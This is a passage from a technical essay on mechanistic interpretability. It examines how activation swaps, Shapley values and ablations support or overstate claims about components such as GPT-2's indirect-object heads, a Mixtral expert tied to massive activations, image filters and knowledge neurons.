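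Integrated-gradient attributions were large at locations where swaps succeeded and small where they failed. The attributions were therefore a reasonable guide to where to look, but the swaps were needed to establish that the location held a comparison between two phrases.

Probes, which are small classifiers trained to read a particular fact from a network's activations, did worse. In BERT, probes found the result of the phrase comparison at nearly every location, while swaps found only a few locations where it affected the output. Geiger and colleagues also construct a network in which a probe could read the sum of two inputs from one unit without error, even though that unit has no connection to the output.

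### How heads got their roles in the indirect-object circuit

Wang and colleagues used related tests to assign roles to the heads that perform indirect object identification in GPT-2 small. They proposed a three-step algorithm: find the names in the sentence, discard any name that appears twice, and output the remaining name. In "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", John appears twice, so the answer is Mary.

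Their main tool was path patching, which replaces a head's output along some of its connections and leaves the others unchanged. To measure a head's direct effect on the answer, they ran the model on a normal prompt and on a copy with three unrelated names. They then reran the normal prompt with that head's output taken from the copy and all other heads frozen at their normal outputs, so that the change couldn't reach the answer through them. Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues classify path patching as a recursive interchange intervention, in which the result of one swap is used in the next.

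#### Name movers and negative heads

Patching heads 9.6, 9.9 and 10.0 in this way substantially lowered the logit difference, while patching 10.7 and 11.10 raised it. The first number is the layer and the second is the head. The researchers now had a more specific importance score, but they still did not know what the heads did.

"Interpretability in the Wild" proposed that the first three heads, which it called name movers, attend to the correct name and copy whatever they attend to. The heads did attend mostly to the correct name, with an average attention of 0.59. The more a head attended to a name, the more its output favoured that name, with a correlation above 0.81.

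Another test checked whether the three heads copy names in general. The researchers took the model's internal state at a name's position, just after the first layer, and multiplied it by the weights that determine what a head writes when it attends there. They then checked whether the name was among the five words with the highest resulting scores. It was for more than 95% of names with each of the three heads, compared with less than 20% for an average head. The test uses no ablation and does not depend on whether the name is the right answer, so it provides information that no coalition table contains.

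Heads 10.7 and 11.10 had the same attention pattern but made the model less likely to predict the names they attended to. When Wang and colleagues reversed the sign of the weights, the same copying test succeeded for 98% of names, compared with 12% for an average head, so they called these heads negative name movers. They speculate that such heads might help the model avoid being too confident when it is wrong, but they did not test this.

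The sign of a negative head's effect can also change. Head 10.7's direct effect on the correct answer became positive after the researchers ablated the three name movers. A Shapley value's average includes many coalitions without the name movers, so it could mix this head's helpful and harmful effects.

#### S-inhibition heads

Wang and colleagues next asked why the name movers attend to Mary and not to John. They patched the connections from earlier heads to the name movers' queries, which determine where those heads attend. Heads 7.3, 7.9, 8.6 and 8.10 had the largest effect. When the researchers patched all four, the name movers attended more to the first John. The four heads therefore normally reduce attention to the repeated name, which is the sentence's subject, so the researchers called them S-inhibition heads.

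These heads could do this by passing on the repeated name itself or the position where it first appeared. To separate these signals, Wang and colleagues built prompts that changed one and preserved the other. For example, swapping the positions of the two names in the first clause inverts the position signal but leaves the repeated name unchanged. They then inserted the four heads' outputs from these prompts into runs on the original prompts.

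| Name signal | Original position signal | Inverted position signal |
| --- | --- | --- |
| original | 3.55 | −0.99 |
| from random names | 2.45 | −1.96 |
| inverted | 1.77 | −3.16 |

The numbers are logit differences, and a negative one means that the model preferred the wrong name. Both signals matter, but position matters more. The results roughly fit

$$\text{logit difference}\approx 2.31\,P+0.99\,T$$

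where $P$ is 1 for the original position signal and −1 for the inverted one, and $T$ is 1, 0 or −1 for the three name signals. With an inverted position signal and the original name signal, for instance, the formula gives −1.32, and the measured value was −0.99. The average error was 7% of the original logit difference. Since the researchers fitted the formula to these same six results, it is a good summary of them but not an independent prediction.

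This experiment comes close to an interchange test of an algorithm's variables, because each swap changes one fact and leaves the other unchanged. Ablating the four heads would have removed both signals at once.

Wang and colleagues used the same method on some earlier heads, which attend from the second John to the first or to the word after it. Replacing these heads' outputs with those from prompts with altered positions caused at least 88% of the drop from patching the S-inhibition heads. Using outputs from prompts with different names in the same positions caused less than 8%. So these earlier heads supply the position signal and contribute little to the name signal.

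#### What the labels leave open

If the model finds the answer by looking for a repeated name, repeating the correct name as well should confuse it. Wang and colleagues added a sentence about Mary, the correct answer, such as "Mary had a good day", so that both names appeared twice. The model then preferred the wrong name 23% of the time, up from 0.7%. When the added sentence was about John instead, it preferred the wrong name only 0.4% of the time, so the extra sentence alone did not cause the errors. This result is fairly strong evidence for the proposed algorithm because the prediction was derived from the algorithm and tested on new prompts. However, Wang and colleagues acknowledge that someone could have found such prompts without knowing the circuit.

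Some labels have weaker support than others. Wang and colleagues did not examine the weights of the heads that seem to detect repeated words closely enough to confirm that they work that way. They also did not explain how the S-inhibition heads find the repeated name or what the feed-forward blocks contribute. Only four of the eight "backup name movers" behaved much like the main name movers before those were removed. The other four had different attention patterns, and one of them mainly copied the wrong name.

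Later sources can also misreport a head's role. Kadem and Zheng (2026), in *Interpreting Transformers Through Attention Head Intervention*, cite the study by Wang and colleagues as evidence that head 9.9 suppresses the answer, but the study identified it as a name mover. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents* (2026) reproduces an answer in which GPT-5 lists 7.6 as an S-inhibition head, although it is not one of the four the study found. A researcher who finds one of these heads at the top of a Shapley ranking should rely on the original experiments for the head's role.

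### Swapping one direction inside a component

A variable may occupy only part of a component or be spread over several, so researchers also swap the activation along a single direction (a weighted combination of units) and leave everything at right angles to it unchanged. Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues extend causal abstraction to these cases because features of interest often overlap in the same neurons.

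Makelov, Lange and Nanda argued in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (2023) that such swaps can succeed for misleading reasons. A network with three hidden units shows the problem. Units 1 and 3 both copy the input x, unit 2 is always 0, and the output is twice unit 2 plus unit 3. The output therefore equals x and comes entirely from unit 3.

Suppose a researcher runs the base input x = +1 and swaps in the average of units 1 and 2 from the source input x = −1. On the base, the units hold 1 and 0, which average 1/2. On the source, they hold −1 and 0, which average −1/2. To change the average to −1/2 while keeping the difference between the units at 1, the swap must set unit 1 to 0 and unit 2 to −1. The output becomes 2 × (−1) + 1 = −1, as we would expect if this direction carried x.

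But unit 1 has no connection to the output, and unit 2 never varies in normal runs. The swap worked by using the information in unit 1 to activate unit 2. Swapping both units completely would set them to −1 and 0 and leave the output at +1. So a result is suspicious if swapping a direction has a larger effect than swapping the whole component that contains it.

In a 2024 reply, Wu, Geiger and colleagues argued that the earlier paper's definition of an illusion also covers explanations most people would accept, and that the illusions in its experiments came from how the swaps were trained and evaluated. The example above holds either way, since anyone can check the arithmetic. The dispute is over how often such cases arise in trained models and whether they should be called illusions.

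Swapping whole components to test a Shapley ranking avoids this problem because each component only takes values it produces on real inputs. The combination of values can still be unusual, since one component's value comes from the source input and the rest come from the base input.

### How many algorithms can fit one network?

The choice of alignment can also make a test too easy to pass. In *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, Sutter and colleagues (2025) proved that, under fairly mild assumptions, any network can be aligned with any algorithm if the alignment can be arbitrarily complicated. They also found alignments with 100% interchange-intervention accuracy on indirect object identification for language models with random weights, which cannot do the task at all.

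If a layer has a different activation pattern for every input, a sufficiently flexible alignment can recover the input from the pattern, compute any variable from it, and produce a new pattern that makes the rest of the network give the predicted output. The alignment then performs the computation that the test was meant to detect in the network.

One response is to limit the alignment, for example to linear maps, but that assumes something about how networks store information. Sutter and colleagues conclude that causal abstraction is not enough for mechanistic interpretability without such assumptions. The objection is weaker when researchers align a variable with a whole attention head before running any swaps, because that leaves little to adjust. Repeating the test on an untrained network is a sensible control, because high accuracy there must come from the alignment.

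Even with a simple alignment, more than one algorithm may pass. A third network also adds four bits, but it copies each bit into its own unit and adds all four in one step. If we align a + b with the first two units, swapping them together gives a′ + b′ + c + d, matching the prediction of the algorithm "add a and b first". If we align a + c with the first and third units, "add a and c first" also passes. Yet no unit holds either sum before the final step.

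An earlier paper by Méloux and others, *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (2025), found this kind of ambiguity systematically. They used very small networks that compute logical functions, so they could list every candidate explanation. Several circuits could reproduce the same behaviour, and a single circuit could have several interpretations. Several algorithms could also align with the same network, and one algorithm could align with different parts of it.

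How much this matters depends on what the explanation is for. In the network with four separate units, both algorithms correctly predict the effects of their swaps, so either is good enough for predicting or controlling the output. Neither supports the stronger claim that the network computes an intermediate sum. Méloux and colleagues raise the possibility that an explanation only needs to provide prediction and control. When two explanations disagree about a swap, the researcher can run that swap.

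### Causes that single swaps miss

Swapping one component at a time can miss some of the same effects as ablating one at a time. Suppose that three units all copy x and the network outputs the majority value. Swapping any one of them never changes the output, whichever input is the base, so the experimenter has to swap two together to change it. If the output is instead the OR of two units, the direction of the swap also matters, as it did for noising and denoising.

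Mueller recommends intervening in both directions for this reason, and searching over groups of components where possible. He considers a full search over groups impractical and suggests greedy searches as a compromise.

Swaps can also miss a backup. In the first network with a spare unit, swapping unit 2 alone never changes the output, so unit 2 looks useless. Ablating unit 1 reveals that unit 2 can take over. The coalition table also shows this, so it is worth keeping when moving on to swaps.

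A second problem that Mueller describes is that the first cause in a chain can have little or no net effect on the final result. In an example from philosophy, a boulder rolls towards a hiker, who ducks and so survives. The boulder caused the hiker to duck, but it did not save the hiker, who would have lived if it had never moved. Similarly, one component may strongly affect a second, and the second may strongly affect the output, while the first has almost no net effect on the output. A test that measures only the output can then miss a component that is essential for explaining how an intermediate result arises.

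Mueller's remedy is to use the activation of an intermediate component as the metric, instead of the model's output. In Pythia 70M, a small language model, previous researchers had found a feature that promotes the next item in a numbered list, but their circuit did not show what activated it. Mueller repeated the search with that feature as the metric. He found earlier features that responded to particular numbers, then others that responded to sequences of numbers, and then others that responded only to increasing sequences. (He labeled these features by hand, based on the inputs that activated each one and the outputs that changed when he ablated it.) However, such a search can return a very large number of components, many of them relevant only to the chosen prompts.

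### When a head is the wrong unit

All these tests assume that the component is a sensible unit to assign a function to. Sharkey and colleagues describe three steps in reverse engineering a network: researchers divide it into parts, propose a function for each, and test the proposal. If the test fails, the proposal may be wrong, or the researchers may have divided the network in the wrong places. Sharkey and colleagues note that neurons and attention heads often respond to several unrelated things.

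A head that does two jobs can pass a test for one of them on a narrow set of prompts, even though a description of that job alone would be incomplete. For example, the induction heads in GPT-2 small predict the next word on repeated sequences of random words, as in the standard account. Wang and colleagues found that in the indirect-object circuit, later heads use the induction heads' output as information about position.

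Several heads can also perform one function together. In *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026) divided the weights of a four-layer language model with 67 million parameters into many simple pieces. They trained the pieces so that few were needed on any one input, and so that ablating any combination of the others, even one chosen to change the output as much as possible, would leave it nearly unchanged. Many of the pieces had recognisable functions, such as attending to the previous word, and those in the attention layers typically spanned several heads.

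If that pattern holds in larger models, swapping one head will often transfer only part of a variable, and its interchange-intervention accuracy will be low even when the algorithm is right. The researcher can then repeat the test on a group of heads. In both networks with a spare unit, for example, swapping the two units together always changes the output to match the source, so the pair carries x. Only swapping the units one at a time can show which has priority.

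## A case with a known answer: one expert in Mixtral 8x7B

One expert in Mixtral 8x7B has a far higher Shapley value than the others in its layer, and separate research gives a good idea of why the model depends on it. We can therefore compare what the score shows with what the expert does.

### The Shapley ranking

Mixtral has 32 layers with eight experts each, and a router in every layer sends each token to two of the eight. Dixit and colleagues scored all 256 experts on nine tasks. Three involved adding, subtracting and multiplying large numbers, five involved identifying the language of a sentence, and one involved naming the capitals of countries. They used the version of Mixtral tuned to follow instructions, compressed its weights to 4 bits, and sampled 1,000 orders, which took almost nine days on one graphics processor.

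Expert 3 in layer 1 dominated its layer in all three domains. Removing it reduced average accuracy by 16% from 87.8%, while removing the other seven experts in that layer made no significant difference.

This result passes most of the checks described earlier. The metric is Mixtral's own accuracy, and the removal experiment directly confirms the expert's importance. The 256 scores add up to at most 0.878, so the average is at most about 0.0034. If an expert's marginal contributions have a standard deviation of 0.1, then 1,000 orders give a standard error of about 0.003. That is nearly as large as the average score, so the ranking of ordinary experts could be unreliable, but sampling error probably doesn't explain a score so far above the rest.

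The paper does not specify whether the 16% drop is in percentage points, which would leave accuracy at about 72%, or relative to the original accuracy, which would leave it at about 74%. Either way, the model kept most of its accuracy without Expert 3. The other removal experiment shows that Expert 3 is enough within its own layer when the other 31 layers are intact, which is a much weaker result than a large solo gain.

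Dixit and colleagues found that scores in layers 0 to 5 were highly correlated across all the tasks, and concluded that experts there are general-purpose. A researcher who had tested only arithmetic might have called this one an arithmetic expert. Dixit and colleagues also acknowledge that their method shows what each unit does but not how it does it.

### The same expert, found another way

Su, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Unveiling Super Experts in Mixture-of-Experts Large Language Models*, looked for experts with unusually large outputs by running Mixtral on ordinary web text and recording the largest value each expert produced. Expert 3 in layer 1 reached 5,600, and the next highest expert reached 302. This search used no task and no ablation.

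The labels refer to the same expert only if both papers number layers and experts the same way. Dixit and colleagues say they count from zero. Su and colleagues do not say this explicitly, but they number the layers of another model, Qwen3-30B-A3B, from 0 to 47, and their list of experts in DeepSeek-R1 includes an expert 0. So in both papers, "layer 1, expert 3" means the fourth expert in the second layer. Su and colleagues do not cite Dixit and colleagues, and the link between the two findings is an inference from the matching labels. Two methods that each picked one expert at random would agree once in 256 times on average.

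Su and colleagues then tested the original, untuned Mixtral on nine benchmarks, skipping Expert 3 whenever the router selected it. As a control, they removed a random expert from the same layer and averaged the results over five runs.

| Benchmark | Intact | Without Expert 3 | Without a random expert in layer 1 | Share of above-chance accuracy lost without Expert 3 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
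| GSM8K (school maths problems) | 57.32 | 24.34 | 57.83 | 58% |
| MMLU (exam questions, four options) | 67.83 | 42.47 | 67.52 | 59% |
| WinoGrande (two options) | 76.56 | 57.22 | 76.55 | 73% |
| BoolQ (yes or no) | 85.02 | 75.66 | 85.14 | 27% |
| Average of all nine | 67.84 | 49.38 | 67.68 | |

Su and colleagues emphasise the damage to mathematical reasoning, and GSM8K has the largest relative drop in raw accuracy. But a model that guesses gets almost nothing on GSM8K and about 50% on WinoGrande. The last column corrects for this by subtracting the guessing rate (0, 25, 50 and 50) from both accuracies. After this correction, WinoGrande, which tests what a word in a sentence refers to, drops more than GSM8K. The large drop in GSM8K is therefore weak evidence that Expert 3 has a special role in mathematics.

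The two papers may also disagree about the size of the effect on GSM8K. Dixit and colleagues report that removing one high-scoring expert did about as much damage as removing the 70 lowest-scoring ones, which reduced performance by 14%. Su and colleagues' figures show a drop of 33 points. Dixit and colleagues do not name the expert they removed in that test, and the two groups used different versions of the model, so it is hard to say whether the results conflict.

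### Massive activations and attention sinks

Expert 3's large outputs matter because they affect attention in later layers. Between layers, a transformer stores each token as a long list of numbers, and each layer adds its output to those numbers. Sun, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Massive Activations in Large Language Models*, found that a few of these numbers are enormous. They call a number a massive activation if its magnitude is above 100 and at least about 1,000 times the median. In Mixtral, the largest reach about 7,000, while the median is about 0.3, and they always appear in the same two places in the list.

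Only a few tokens have massive activations. Sun, Chen and colleagues found them in Mixtral at the first token, at punctuation, and at some words with little meaning, such as "and" and "of". *House of Cards* (2024) reports a narrower pattern, with massive activations at the first punctuation mark, or at the beginning-of-text marker if the prompt starts with one.

An attention sink is a token that receives a large share of attention from many heads, whatever the token means. A head's attention weights must add up to 1, so even a head with nothing useful to contribute has to attend somewhere. If it puts 95% of its attention on a token whose value vector is close to zero, it adds very little to the model's state.

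Sun, Canziani and colleagues (2026), in *The Spike, the Sparse and the Sink*, explain how the first phenomenon leads to the second in the Llama and Qwen models. Before each attention block, the model rescales every token's list $h$ of $d$ numbers to a fixed length:

$$\tilde h=\sqrt{d}\,\frac{h}{\lVert h\rVert}$$

Suppose a token's vector has 4,096 numbers, of which two are 7,000 and 5,000 and the rest are about 0.3 in size. The vector's norm is about 8,600 and $\sqrt{d}$ is 64, so rescaling turns the two large numbers into about 52 and 37 and shrinks the others to about 0.002. In an ordinary token, where every number is about 0.3 in size, they would all become about 1. Rescaling therefore removes almost everything that distinguishes one token with massive activations from another. The attention heads receive nearly the same input from all these tokens, so a head can learn to attend to them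 by default. *Massive Spikes in LLMs are Bias Vectors* (2026) adds that the weights used to compute values turn this common vector into one close to zero, so attending to it changes little.

Su and colleagues tested the link between experts and sinks in Qwen3-30B-A3B, where three experts in successive layers build up the massive activations. When they removed all three, the massive activations disappeared, and attention to the first token fell by about 90% in most layers. They did not report this measurement for Mixtral, but they found that its massive activations form in a single layer and that only Expert 3 met their criteria for producing them. Removing Expert 3 therefore probably destroys Mixtral's attention sinks too, though they did not show this directly.

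An expert can have a large output without being important. Some experts in the last layer of Qwen3 also have extreme outputs, but removing three of them raised perplexity only from 8.70 to 8.71, while removing the three early experts raised it to 59.86. The last layer's outputs come too late to help form massive activations.

### Does the expert carry information about the task?

If Expert 3 carried out a step of addition, its output should depend on the numbers being added. Evidence from other models suggests that massive activations are nearly constant, whatever the input. When Sun, Chen and colleagues set four of them to zero in LLaMA2-7B, average accuracy on five benchmarks fell from 68.95% to 36.75%. When they set them to their mean values instead, accuracy was 68.94%, so the model needs these activations to be large but works about as well when they don't vary with the input.

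The same contrast appeared in the toy game, where the constant component $g$ scored 1/2 under zero ablation and 0 under mean ablation. Dixit and colleagues excluded an expert's contribution from the computation, which is close to setting it to zero. If Mixtral behaves like LLaMA2-7B, replacing Expert 3's output at each sink token with its usual output there would remove much of its score. An average over all tokens would not work as the replacement, because it would give ordinary tokens part of the spike and sink tokens too little of it.

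Sun, Chen and colleagues ran this comparison on only two LLaMA2 models, so the result for Mixtral is a prediction. *A Refined Analysis of Massive Activations in LLMs* (2025) repeated the two replacements on a wider range of models. According to *Transformer MLP Gate Thresholds Are Couplings to a Carried Reference Direction* (2026), it found that suppressing massive activations does not harm every model.

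A more general argument follows from Mixtral's architecture, in which a token can attend only to itself and earlier tokens, so nothing later in the prompt can affect the first token. If every prompt begins with the same marker, Expert 3's output at that marker is the same for an addition problem as for a German sentence. That output can't contain information about the numbers to be added, and an interchange intervention there would replace it with an identical one.

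This argument does not cover any ordinary tokens the router may also send to Expert 3, and the expert's work on those could be specific to a task. An experimenter could separate the two roles by removing the expert only at the first token, and then only at all other tokens. If the first removal caused almost all the damage, the expert's importance would come from its constant output.

### Testing for general support

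The easiest way to look for general support is to score the component on unrelated tasks. Because Shapley values are additive, a component that helps arithmetic and language identification equally scores zero on the difference between the two accuracies, even if it ranks high on both. But the two metrics need comparable scales, or differences in guessing rates can look like specialisation.

A component can help with every task without being merely support. For example, an expert that joins the pieces of words split into several tokens would matter for arithmetic instructions, German sentences and the names of countries, but its output would depend on the words in the prompt. Scores on unrelated tasks cannot distinguish this expert from one with a constant output.

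A more informative test is to remove the task from the input and see whether the component's contribution changes. *Every Component Is a Lookup* (Chen, Plaat and van Stein, 2026) does this for the indirect object identification task in GPT-2 small. It compares ordinary prompts, in which one name appears twice, with matched prompts in which no name repeats. The method traces a component's contribution backwards through a single run of the model and divides it among earlier components as "credit". It does not use ablation or compute Shapley values.

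The following figures give the share of credit that five heads received for their input to the circuit's S-inhibition heads.

| Head | In the known circuit? | Credit with a repeated name | Credit without one |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 3.0 | yes | 4.39% | 0.21% |
| 5.5 | yes | 3.01% | 0.25% |
| 0.11 | no | 13.86% | 14.40% |
| 0.1 | yes | 10.82% | 14.65% |
| 0.10 | yes | 12.09% | 9.08% |

Heads 3.0 and 5.5 lost over 90% of their credit when the name no longer repeated. Head 0.11, in the first layer, received more credit than either, and its credit hardly changed. Chen, Plaat and van Stein suggest that components in this layer act like a bias term, a constant that the model adds regardless of the input. Ranking the heads by credit on the original prompts alone would have put head 0.11 at the top of this table.

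The test can miss members of a circuit. Heads 0.1 and 0.10 belong to the group that Wang and colleagues identified as detecting repeated words, yet both kept most or all of their credit when no name was repeated. These heads write at every position in the text, which may hide a smaller, task-specific contribution. A large fall in credit is therefore good evidence that a component is involved in the task, but stable credit is only a reason to suspect that it provides general support. The test also requires a suitable control prompt. Chen, Plaat and van Stein had none for a second task, in which the model completes a year with a later one.

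A researcher could give Mixtral two seven-digit numbers and ask it either to add them or to repeat the first one. The prompts would be almost identical, but only one would require arithmetic. If removing Expert 3 impaired repeating as much as adding, the expert's importance for addition would probably not come from performing a step of the addition.

### Parts and background conditions

Philosophers of science have a similar problem in deciding what belongs to a mechanism. A person whose heart stops cannot do mental arithmetic, but the heart is only a background condition for adding, something the mechanism needs in order to run but that isn't part of it.

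In *Explaining the Brain* (2007), the philosopher Carl Craver proposed a test called mutual manipulability. A component belongs to the mechanism for a behaviour if changing the component changes the behaviour and changing the behaviour changes the component. Ablation tests only the first condition. Removing the task from the input comes close to testing the second, since it checks whether the component does something different when the model is not performing the task. Expert 3 meets the first condition for arithmetic, but it must fail the second at a fixed first token, because its output there cannot depend on the task.

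Mental arithmetic can raise heart rate, so the heart might pass both halves of the criterion unless the test also requires the change to be relevant to the answer. Michael Baumgartner and Alexander Gebharter argued in 2016 that the second half is not a clean experiment, because a behaviour consists of the activities of its parts, and nobody can change the behaviour without directly changing some of those activities. In 2021, Craver, Stuart Glennan and Mark Povich responded to such objections with a revised account, in which the parts of a mechanism are those that lie causally between its input and output.

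The revised account is easier to apply to a neural network because an experimenter can change the prompt without intervening on the components. It also gives the same result for Expert 3's output at a fixed first token. That output affects the answer to an addition problem, but it is not on the causal path from the numbers to the answer because the numbers do not affect it.

However, whether something is a background condition depends on which behaviour we want to explain. Expert 3 is probably part of the mechanism that creates attention sinks in Mixtral, where it has a fairly specific role. It writes very large numbers into certain tokens so that later heads can attend to them by default.

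Researchers still disagree about why models need this mechanism. *A Unifying View of Attention Sinks* (2026) examines the idea that a sink lets a head do nothing when it has nothing to add, but notes that massive activations alone do not show that a head is doing this. *Understanding the Importance of Massive Activations through Adversarial Robustness* (2026) describes earlier evidence that sinks prevent too much mixing of information between tokens. Sun, Canziani and colleagues argue that sinks make some heads concentrate on nearby words. These explanations are compatible, and sinks may serve different purposes in different heads.

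Su and colleagues suggest that these experts also help the model recognise where a text should end. After they removed the three experts from Qwen3, it repeated itself until it reached the length limit. They also found that features linked to the most important weights in Llama-3.2-1B, a small model without experts, responded strongly to the end-of-text marker. Both findings are weak evidence. Repetition is a common symptom of a badly damaged language model. The features come from a different model, and they may respond to the marker only because it is the kind of token that tends to have massive activations.

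Newer experiments show that a model can learn to work without massive activations. Sun, Canziani and colleagues trained 7-billion-parameter models from scratch, changing one design choice at a time. Adding an extra rescaling step after each block reduced the largest activation from 3,818 to 520. Perplexity improved slightly, from 10.1 to 9.8, and attention sinks were almost as common as before. *The Life Cycle of a Massive Activation* (2026) describes another training change that suppresses massive activations but not sinks. *Attention Sink in Transformers* (2026), a survey, reports that both disappeared when researchers trained GPT-2 with an explicit bias in its attention layers.

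A large drop in accuracy when Expert 3 is removed shows that the trained Mixtral relies on it, but a model of the same size trained differently might not need such an expert. To test the expert's proposed role in Mixtral, a researcher could measure the share of attention on the first token instead of accuracy. If the proposal is right, removing Expert 3 should sharply reduce that share, and restoring only its usual output at the first token should reverse most of the reduction.

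## Other cases where the label went beyond the score

Expert 3 in Mixtral is unusual because separate research helps explain its high score. More often, researchers compute a score and then name the component after what activates it or what fails when it is removed. Four studies show how far such names can go beyond the evidence. Two computed Shapley values, one for filters in image networks and one for a small network that plays a video game. The other two used closely related methods, one scoring neurons with integrated gradients and the other removing a computer chip's transistors one at a time.

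None of the four is a documented case of an experiment refuting a mechanism claim based on Shapley values. The closest is the dispute over "knowledge neurons", where later tests counted against a published interpretation, but those neurons' high scores came from integrated gradients.

### Filters named after pictures

Inception-v3 lost most of its accuracy when Ghorbani and Zou removed its twenty highest-scoring filters. Removing the top thirty reduced its accuracy to chance, which is strong evidence that the network needs those filters as a group.

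The scores mostly measure what filters contribute in a lightly damaged network. Removing about 10% of the filters at random broke Inception-v3, so the researchers stopped measuring each sampled order once accuracy fell below a threshold and counted all remaining contributions as zero. Most orders ended before 1,500 removals, or about 9% of the filters. A high score here therefore means that removing the filter does damage when up to about 1,500 others are already missing, which isn't evidence that the filter can do anything alone.

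The scores also depend on how the network was trained. Ghorbani and Zou trained two copies of SqueezeNet, a smaller network with 2,976 filters, to classify faces as male or female. They trained the second copy with dropout, which switches off filters at random and so encourages the network to develop substitutes. Scores in that copy clustered closer to zero, and the network kept working after they removed almost half of its filters, lowest-scoring first. Two filters that do the same job in the two copies could therefore have quite different scores.

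The researchers named high-scoring filters in Inception-v3 by looking at the photographs that excited each one most strongly, along with an artificial image optimised to excite it. They used the score to choose which filters to look at, but based the labels, such as "vertical stripes" and "crowdedness", entirely on these pictures.

In their study of dumbbells, Ghorbani and Zou measured recall, the share of dumbbell photographs that the network labelled as dumbbells. They set aside the 20% of filters that contributed most to overall accuracy and ranked the rest by their contribution to recall. Removing the top 40 sharply reduced recall but left overall accuracy intact. One of the leading filters responded to dumbbell-like shapes, and another to people with visible arms. Ghorbani and Zou suggest that the second filter matters because arms and dumbbells often appear together in photographs.

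This is a reasonable guess, but other explanations fit the same evidence. The filter might respond to something that a forearm and a dumbbell have in common, such as a smooth, rounded bar. It might also make the network more likely to label any photograph of a person as a dumbbell. That would raise recall too, because recall doesn't count photographs of other things that the network wrongly labels as dumbbells.

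The sample was also small. The researchers used 25 photographs per class to compute the scores and another 25 to test the removals. For the carousel class, recall fell to 20% (five photographs) after ten removals and 8% (two photographs) after twenty.

An interchange intervention could separate the explanations. The experimenter would run the network on a photograph without arms or dumbbells, but replace the filter's output with its output on a photograph of bare arms. If the network uses arms as evidence of a dumbbell, the dumbbell logit should rise. If the filter responds only to the dumbbell itself, the logit should rise only when the source photograph contains a dumbbell. Ghorbani and Zou did not run this test, so "arms" describes what activates the filter, and the filter's role remains a hypothesis.

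### Filters that an attack relied on

Ghorbani and Zou also looked for the filters "most vulnerable" to adversarial attacks. Removing 16 of them almost completely stopped the attack they tested. These filters were largely different from the ones that mattered for accuracy, since the two sets of scores had a rank correlation of only 0.3.

If these filters were the source of the network's weakness, the edited network should also resist new attacks. But the researchers say that an attacker who knows which filters are missing can design a new attack that still works, though they report no success rate for one.

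This is probably because an attacker uses whichever route through the network is easiest. Suppose an attack could work through either of two groups of filters, P or Q, and the attacker designs the altered images to use P. Removing P stops the attack and removing Q changes nothing, so P gets the whole Shapley value. But an attacker who starts with P already removed will design images that use Q, so the score depends on the particular attack as well as on the filters.

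The label still has some support. After Ghorbani and Zou removed the 16 filters, attacks designed against other kinds of network had a 37% lower success rate on average. The filters therefore matter to more than one attack, even though removing them doesn't make the network safe.

### "Culprit" filters and biased predictions

The first copy of SqueezeNet, the one without dropout, was 98% accurate on CelebA, the celebrity faces used to train it, but only 54.7% accurate on Black women's faces in a separate test set called PPB. Ghorbani and Zou scored each filter by its contribution to accuracy on PPB and removed those with the most negative scores, which they called "culprits". Accuracy on Black women's faces rose to 81.9%, measured on images they had not used to compute the scores.

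The averages they report suggest that this gain had a cost. PPB contains four groups (Black women, white women, Black men and white men), which the paper describes as equally represented. Average accuracy rose from 84.9% to 91.7%, or 6.8 points, so the changes in the four groups must add up to

$$4\times 6.8 = 27.2\ \text{points}$$

Accuracy on Black women's faces rose by 81.9 − 54.7 = 27.2 points, which accounts for the total change across the four groups. The changes in the other three groups must therefore cancel out, to within about half a point of rounding. Since the paper also reports a substantial improvement for white women, accuracy on the two groups of men must have fallen by about as much in total as it rose for white women. We would expect this if the edit made the network more likely to answer "woman" for any face. The edited network may still be fairer, but it may not have become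 better at recognising anything.

The experiment also provides little evidence about how the bias arose. A culprit filter might respond to short hair, dark skin or the lighting of the photograph. If these features tend to occur together in the test images, removing the filter has much the same effect whichever one it responds to. We also can't tell from the removal why the network learned to use the filter. The training photographs may have included too few Black women, or the filter may have learned a shortcut that works for celebrities and fails for other people.

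Ghorbani and Zou compare finding a responsible component to finding the part that made a car break down. The comparison is imperfect because removing the filters identified as responsible slightly lowered accuracy on CelebA, so they seem to have helped somewhat with the kind of photograph the network learned from. An experimenter could find out what these filters respond to by editing one feature of a face at a time and measuring their outputs. Testing whether the training data caused the bias would require retraining the network on a different mix of faces.

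### Do knowledge neurons store facts?

Dai, Dong and colleagues (2022), in *Knowledge Neurons in Pretrained Transformers*, looked for the neurons that BERT uses to complete factual sentences such as "The capital of Azerbaijan is ___". They scored neurons in the feed-forward blocks with integrated gradients. Niu, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *What Does the Knowledge Neuron Thesis Have to do with Knowledge?*, give the formula in this form:

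$$\alpha_i=\bar w_i\int_0^1\frac{\partial P(\gamma \bar w_i)}{\partial w_i}\,d\gamma$$

Here $\bar w_i$ is the neuron's normal value and $P$ is the probability of the right word. The formula adds up the neuron's effect on $P$ as its value rises gradually from zero to $\bar w_i$.

Integrated gradients is closest to the Shapley value when all components rise from zero together. For example, suppose a network outputs $g \times x$ and both components equal 1. If they rise together, each gets a score of $\int_0^1\gamma\,d\gamma=\tfrac12$, the same as its Shapley value under zero ablation. If $x$ rises while $g$ stays at 1, $x$ gets a score of $\int_0^1 1\,d\gamma=1$, which equals the drop in output when $x$ is removed.

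Only neuron $i$ changes in the formula above, so the integral equals $P(\bar w_i)-P(0)$, the drop in probability when the experimenter sets that neuron to zero. This makes the score closer to a removal drop than to a Shapley value, which is one reason to treat the case as an analogue.

The method typically identifies two to five neurons for each fact. Dai and colleagues found that setting them to zero lowered the probability of the right answer and had little effect on other answers. Their abstract cautiously describes the neurons' activity as "positively correlated" with expressing the fact. The name "knowledge neurons" suggests the stronger claim that the neurons store the facts.

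#### Early objections

Researchers questioned this interpretation within weeks of the first draft. In the comments on a 2021 forum post titled *Knowledge Neurons in Pretrained Transformers*, a commenter addressed as Paul noted that removing the neurons for a fact reduced the probability of the right answer by only about 40%, so the model evidently retained much of the information about the fact. He added that researchers could get such results "even if the mechanical story of what the neuron is doing is 100% wrong".

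The post's author replied that finding the first 40% of where a fact is stored would still be progress. But a 40% fall in probability doesn't mean that 40% of the fact was in those neurons, because the same percentage can reflect very different effects inside the model. A fall from 0.99 to 0.594 and a fall from 0.5 to 0.3 are both 40%, but the first lowers the log-odds of the right answer by about 4.2 and the second by about 0.85.

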